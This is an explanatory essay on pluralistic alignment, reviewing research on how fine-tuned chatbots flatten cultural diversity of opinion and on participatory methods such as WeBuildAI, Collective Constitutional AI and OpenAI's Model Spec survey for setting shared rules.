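Lost diversity isn't always a harm. One survey question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The fine-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, though Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model predicted Kenyans' answers wrongly, but the human rights limits discussed earlier would require "never" as a basis for advice. For the woman's question about her course, though, lost diversity means that the chatbot gives every user the majority's answer and overrides the values of everyone who disagrees.

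### Training on the whole spread of answers

One reply to the objection is to train models on how opinions divide, so that a minority's answer keeps its share. Whether this works depends on the training rule. Ziaei tried rewarding a model for each answer in proportion to the number of people who gave it. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and the model answers A with probability *q*. Its average reward is

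0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*,

which is highest when the model always answers A. As this arithmetic predicts, the spread fell to 21% of the human figure.

Under the ordinary loss for predicting text, the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's real answer. Its average penalty is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = 0.6, the true share. Supervised fine-tuning uses this loss. When Agarwal and colleagues tried it in place of DPO, their models kept 23% to 30% of the variation between countries, compared with 18%. But the models in *Aligned but Flattened* collapsed under supervised fine-tuning, so the right loss doesn't guarantee a good result.

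Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, combined this loss with a different kind of training example, in which a description is followed by many answers from the same source in random order. Since the model can't know which answer comes next, it does best by matching its probabilities to how common each answer is. The researchers trained three models this way and tested them on data from new sources.

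One test used individuals from the World Values Survey. The chat version of Google's Gemma-3-12B gave people's real answers a typical probability of less than 2%, while the version with spectrum tuning gave them about 26%. The model's top answer matched the real one only slightly more often, rising from 40.4% to 42.6%. Spectrum tuning therefore mainly corrected the model's overconfidence in one answer, which is the fault involved in flattening.

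Developers can also add variety without retraining. Ziaei sent 5% of questions to a smaller model that had not been trained on the survey, which raised the spread from 51% to 62% overall and from 13% to 36% for Nigeria. But the smaller model was right only 39% of the time, so some of the added variety was probably error. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, had a model answer in the role of many different people, whose values they drew from survey data, and combined the answers. This reduced errors most for countries that models usually represent poorly, and the combined answers came close to the human spread.

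These methods are useful for predicting survey results, but they don't solve the problem of how to advise individuals. Even if a model's answers match the division of opinion in a town, the advice each woman gets still depends on chance, as it did with the chatbot that picked its replies at random.

### Training for the individual or for an open answer

Another approach is to tailor the chatbot's answer to the user's values, but demographic details are a poor guide to those values. Ziaei's descriptions included age, sex, religion, trust in others and where someone falls between traditional and secular values, yet the model still treated Nigerians as nearly identical.

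More information about the person helps. Ziaei cites Park and colleagues (2024), who built a model of each participant from a two-hour interview. These models reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Few users would sit through such an interview, and a record of a woman's private views could harm her if her family read it.

A chatbot could use what the woman writes in the conversation, but ordinary chat training may make it worse at doing so. Sorensen and colleagues gave models a series of examples, many of them one person's earlier answers, and asked them to predict the next one. Chat training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in seven. Models trained with spectrum tuning mostly matched or slightly exceeded the versions from before chat training. This is moderate evidence that developers can restore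 a model's ability to adapt to a person, though the study tested predictions, not advice.

The remaining reply is to offer several answers and let the user choose. This addresses overriding most directly but has the least research behind it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated a clear aim and a real human population to compare with. Only four of these tested whether a model covers a range of views that people hold, and all four used a general population rather than particular countries or subgroups.

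*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two methods for measuring this kind of coverage. OvertonBench uses human judgements to measure how many viewpoints a model's output represents. PluralEval extracts opinions from real discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model check which groups of opinions a reply expresses. Either could help a developer check whether a chatbot mentions the views that women in the town hold about family consent.

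A developer could use DPO to train a chatbot to give such replies. In the preferred reply of each example, the chatbot would ask what matters to the woman or describe both options, and in the rejected reply it would decide for her. Flattening would do less damage, because the reply everyone received would leave the decision open. The developer would still need examples in which a woman has already decided and wants practical help, or the chatbot might keep asking her to reconsider.

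## Revising the objective or the written rules

Developers can also close a gap without collecting new training examples by changing the system's objective or its written instructions. Anyone can read and dispute an instruction such as "ask why the family objects before advising", which isn't true of a model's weights. But one objective or instruction has to serve many people, so somebody must first turn their conflicting judgements into a single rule. Researchers worked on this problem in recommendation and allocation systems before chatbots were common.

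### Food deliveries chosen by voting models

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The dispatchers often chose based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help dispatchers choose, which meant deciding how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

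Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), put this question to 23 participants, who were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. The process took a year:

1. The researchers chose factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation.
2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. A program used the answers to fit a weight for each factor, so that a recipient's score is the weighted sum of its factors.
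3. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. They then saw how both models behaved and chose the one that better represented their beliefs.
4. For every donation, each person's model ranked all the eligible recipients. The system combined the rankings by Borda count, in which an option in position *k* out of *m* earns *m* − *k* points.
5. A dispatcher saw the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with reasons, and made the final choice.

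All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three staff members therefore had about five times as many votes as each of the eight people from recipient organisations.

On average, the fitted models predicted 83% of participants' choices on new pairs, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. Ten of the 15 people who finished the process preferred their fitted model. The director of a shelter kept his own rule although it was less accurate (76% against 90%), because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than from case-by-case choices. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas but favoured short journeys when choosing between pairs, so her vote would have sent food to different places depending on how the researchers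 had asked her.

The researchers tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table measures inequality between recipients, from 0 if all receive the same number of donations to 100 if one receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |

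The more equal distribution is weak evidence that participation helped, because choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. Almost any algorithm would have spread the food more evenly than dispatchers who tended to remember places they had served recently. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since random choice would not have produced it. Lee and colleagues did not test an algorithm that experts had designed without the participants, so it is unclear how much the year of consultation added. The results also come from a simulation, in which volunteers could not refuse long drives.

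The people who eat the food took no part because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. The project therefore shows that people without programming experience can set an objective, but not that the result respects the values of those who depend on it most. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page describes continuing work with an international food rescue organisation on ways to scale up the method.

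### A recommender that Wikipedia editors corrected

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) revised a recommendation tool while people were using it. The tool recommends new Wikipedia editors to WikiProjects, which are groups of volunteers who look after articles on one subject, such as military history. Before building it, they asked project members what they wanted, and 59 people from 17 projects replied. The organisers refused to let software send the invitations, and one wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". The tool therefore only suggested names, and organisers decided whom to invite.

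Organisers preferred editors with some experience, but Wikipedia as a whole needed to keep its beginners. A single ranking would have put the experienced editors at the top, so the researchers ranked the two groups separately. Organisers then invited 34% of the experienced editors they saw and 32% of the beginners.

The tool delivered four batches of recommendations over six months. After the first batch, organisers complained that some of the suggested editors had a record of vandalism, and that they could not follow the reasons for some suggestions. The researchers made these changes:

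- They filtered out editors whom Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned.
- They rewrote the explanations to say how each editor might help the project.
- They withdrew two of the four ranking methods, whose logic had confused organisers, and later brought one back with a new explanation.
- After the second batch, they raised the thresholds. The simplest method, for example, now required at least five recent edits to the project's articles.

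That method only counted an editor's recent edits to the project's articles. Organisers invited 47% of the editors it suggested. They invited 28% of those suggested by a method that looked for editors who had worked on the same articles as members, 22% for a method based on messages exchanged with members, and 16% for one based on broad topics. These figures compare the four methods over the whole trial, so they do not measure how much the revisions helped. Organisers may have preferred the edit count because it found better candidates or because they could quickly check why it had suggested someone.

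Experienced editors invited by the organisers reduced their work on the project's articles by 19% over two weeks, while similar editors who received no invitation reduced theirs by 62%. The gap may exist because the organisers picked the keenest people. But a standard invitation from the researchers made no measurable difference, which gives some support to the organisers' view that invitations should come from a person.

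Organisers could ask for a vandalism filter because they understood what the tool did. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, write that the difficulty of explaining algorithms is a barrier to this kind of feedback. They add that designers lack a general understanding of which technical choices serve which values. A designer who learns that "respect for parents" matters to users still has to guess which part of the formula to change.

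### Ranking a feed by what users say they want

Few users of commercial platforms get to make such corrections. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that users mostly influence a recommender only through the actions its designers chose to measure, so a click on an insulting post counts as a success even if the user regrets it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds, ranked by predicted engagement, and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. The engagement-ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by whether each user said they wanted to see them, angry and hostile content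 fell. The new ranking might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

This is good evidence that clicks and stated judgements can lead to different feeds, but weaker evidence that people would be happier with a feed based on stated judgements, because the researchers calculated the new ranking afterwards and nobody used it. A feed based on stated judgements also avoids the food charity's problem, since each user's ranking can follow that user's own answers.

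### How the counting rule can decide the outcome

When one rule has to serve everyone, the method of counting people's judgements can matter as much as the judgements themselves. Suppose 100 women rank three possible rules for a chatbot that gives family advice. Under rule A, the chatbot puts the woman's independence first. Under rule B, it asks what matters to her and describes both courses of action. Under rule C, it puts her family's consent first.

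| Group | Women | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | A | B | C |
| 2 | 25 | B | C | A |
| 3 | 20 | C | B | A |

In a majority vote, rule A wins with 55 of the 100 first choices. Under the Borda count, a first choice earns two points and a second choice one:

A = 55 × 2 = 110
B = 55 × 1 + 25 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 125
C = 25 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 65

Rule B wins under the Borda count because no woman ranks it last. This method lets a widely acceptable option beat one that a majority prefers but everyone else ranks last. This probably reduces overriding here, though the 55 women could fairly complain that they had outvoted the others.

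The Borda result also depends on which options are listed. If the developer leaves out rule C, which came last, rule A beats rule B by 55 points to 45. The person who drafts the options can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Comparisons of replies have a similar limit, because people can choose only from the candidates they are shown.

Zhu and colleagues instead used a principle that works like a veto. They first removed any design that some affected people strongly opposed, such as fully automatic invitations, and then favoured designs that some people liked and nobody else strongly opposed. If groups 2 and 3 strongly opposed rule A, and group 1 strongly opposed rule C, only rule B would remain. This protects minorities well, but on a divisive subject it may leave no rule.

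### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and CIP applied public voting to a language model in 2023 and published the results in 2024. They started from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible replies according to written principles, and its choices replace human preferences. They tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that this kind of AI training could not teach,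 leaving 275 of the participants' statements.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then ranked each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2).

They kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic was then using. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree, the product is 0.665 and the statement fails, even if the first group is nine times as large and over 92% of all participants agree.

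The formula protects only groups that the sorting detects. If 20 people from a small religious community belong to an opinion group of 500, their unanimous opposition lowers that group's agreement by no more than four percentage points. The highest-ranked statements also tend to be ones few people would dispute. The statement "AI should be respectful" became the rule "Choose the response that is most respectful", which does not settle whether respect for the woman with the training course means deferring to her parents or backing her decision.

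The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution: one used the public's and the other used Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
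|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |
| Resemblance to American political opinion | 2 to 3 points lower | 2 to 3 points higher |

Paid raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness they slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's principles, and the difference in scores implies it won about 53% of comparisons. The loss in ability was therefore very small, which supports the part of premise 4 about acceptable drawbacks.

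Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that a model trained on Americans' principles resembled American opinion less. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion on political questions, probably in response to the public's demand for impartiality. The model may therefore have been doing what the participants asked, even though a researcher who compared the models' opinions with people's would have concluded that public input made things worse.

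A separate group of paid workers rated the models, and nobody checked the results with the participants. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution. The experiment shows that public principles can change a model's behaviour with little downside, but it does not show that the people who voted would have recognised the result as theirs.

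### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started with people's judgements of particular replies instead of general statements. The participants were the same people, about 1,000 in all, who produced the criteria in CoVal, and around a third lived in the United States. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English.

Participants ranked four replies to each prompt. Three represented different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and had this "Model Spec Ranker" rank the same replies according to the document.

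People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without the agreement ceiling for these participants. It may also be a poor measure of the Model Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document. A model with that training might agree with people almost as often without seeing the document. Running the ranker without the Model Spec would have shown how much of the agreement came from the written rules.

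The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In the automated approach, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more often with the participants. One version read large batches of conversations and another read one conversation at a time. Their proposals overlapped considerably. In the other approach, a researcher read the participants' judgements and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not mention the subject.

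| | Automated drafting | Researcher-led drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Can process many more people's judgements | Can notice what people imply |
| Main weakness | Depends on how the ranker reads the rules | Takes too much time as numbers grow |
| Test of a proposal | Does the ranker agree with people more often? | Do people's explanations support it? |

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The automated method also carries a risk, familiar from other forms of training, that a change will score well because it suits the ranker's peculiarities but have a different effect on the chatbot people use.

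OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next release of the Model Spec, deferred others to later work, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some proposals clarified what the document already intended where its wording was ambiguous, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI considers a proposal less likely to succeed if it would change a rule that ranks higher in the document's order of authority.

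Reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. OpenAI gives targeted political persuasion as an example of a danger that people cannot see when they judge one reply at a time. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an erotic story may also not have thought about children's access to it or about users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. These are good reasons not to adopt every popular proposal, but they also gave the company the most freedom to refuse on the subjects where the public disagreed with it most.

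OpenAI never asked the participants whether they supported the final proposals. It acknowledges this, and says that knowing whether people really supported a change would require asking them directly about the change and its effects. This matters because each step added an interpretation. People ranked replies, a model or researcher inferred a general rule from the rankings, and reviewers edited the rule. A participant who preferred a frank answer about one politician might not endorse a rule that allows frank answers about all of them.

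The study therefore covers asking, comparing and part of revising. To complete the check, OpenAI would have needed to show people replies from a model trained on the revised rules and measure the gap again. Without that, the published change is evidence that OpenAI responded to the survey, but not that it reduced overriding. Critics who warn about participation without power could add that participants had no say in what counted as a good reason to refuse.

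### What became of the public's input

Anthropic adopted a small part of the results of its experiment. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to their constitution. It has since replaced its list of principles with the longer constitution of January 2026. Anthropic says it received feedback on that document from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it doesn't mention a public vote. Americans' votes in 2023 may have influenced the document indirectly, but there is no clear sign that they did.

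Public input is more visible in OpenAI's process, though still hard to trace. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) attributes many changes since the first version to feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but does not link specific changes to specific sources. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

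The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Both defaults bear on whether a model overrides users' cultural values, but OpenAI presents the revision as part of its own work on getting models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations. It is unclear whether any of the 1,000 participants influenced the revision. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

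The case of the woman with the training course shows how much the new defaults leave open. Supporting her agency means strengthening her ability to choose for herself, while following relevant social norms could mean taking seriously the expectation that a daughter consults her parents. A chatbot could satisfy both by asking what she wants and helping her talk to her parents, but it could also use either default to justify deciding for her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A worked example about a family like this woman's would be more useful, and women in her position could help write it.

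### One shared rule or separate defaults

The methods described so far mostly produce one rule for everyone. OpenAI concedes that no single default will satisfy everybody on some questions, and suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values.

Separate defaults for each group suit more people than a shared one if the developer can tell which group a user belongs to. In the earlier example of two equal-sized groups, 90% of women in the first and 30% in the second want their family's consent, so a shared default of "get your family's consent first" suits 60% overall. Giving the second group the opposite default raises this to 80%.

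But the chatbot has to guess which group a woman belongs to. When it guesses wrong, the default suits only 10% of women in the first group and 30% in the second, or 20% on average. If it guesses right with probability *p*, the share of women it suits is

80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) per cent,

which exceeds 60% only if *p* is above two-thirds. Language and location might not identify a woman's community that reliably, especially if she has moved to a city or writes in English. Even with perfect guesses, the defaults would still override the values of one woman in five.

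Another advantage of a shared rule is that people can read it, criticise it and tell whether a reply breaks it, whereas a user may never learn which of several defaults she has been given. A shared rule also gives everyone the same protection. If a chatbot's default for one community were to defer to fathers, a girl in that community would get less help than a girl elsewhere, and whoever claimed to speak for the community would have an incentive to write the default that way.

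One compromise would use OpenAI's existing distinction between hard rules, which nobody can override, and defaults, which users and the organisations that build on its models can change. The human rights limits could be hard rules, while a women's organisation with its own careers chatbot could write the default for advice about families. A woman who uses a general chatbot can change a default by saying what she wants, but only if she realises that the chatbot is following one.

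For general chatbots, the best shared rule is probably a procedural one that tells the chatbot to ask about the user's values, or describe the alternatives fairly, when a choice depends on values the user has not expressed. Communities can disagree about parents and careers and still accept such a rule, as all three groups accepted rule B in the example, at least as a second choice. Some people want a direct answer, and repeated questions are tiresome, so the rule should let a user ask for a verdict. No study described here has tested whether such a rule reduces overriding in practice.

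Allocation systems can't use this solution because a van full of food has to go to one place, so some people's priorities will go unmet however carefully the charity consults them. At most, the charity can publish the weights, let the people affected help choose the counting rule, and keep a person in charge who can override the ranking when it is wrong.
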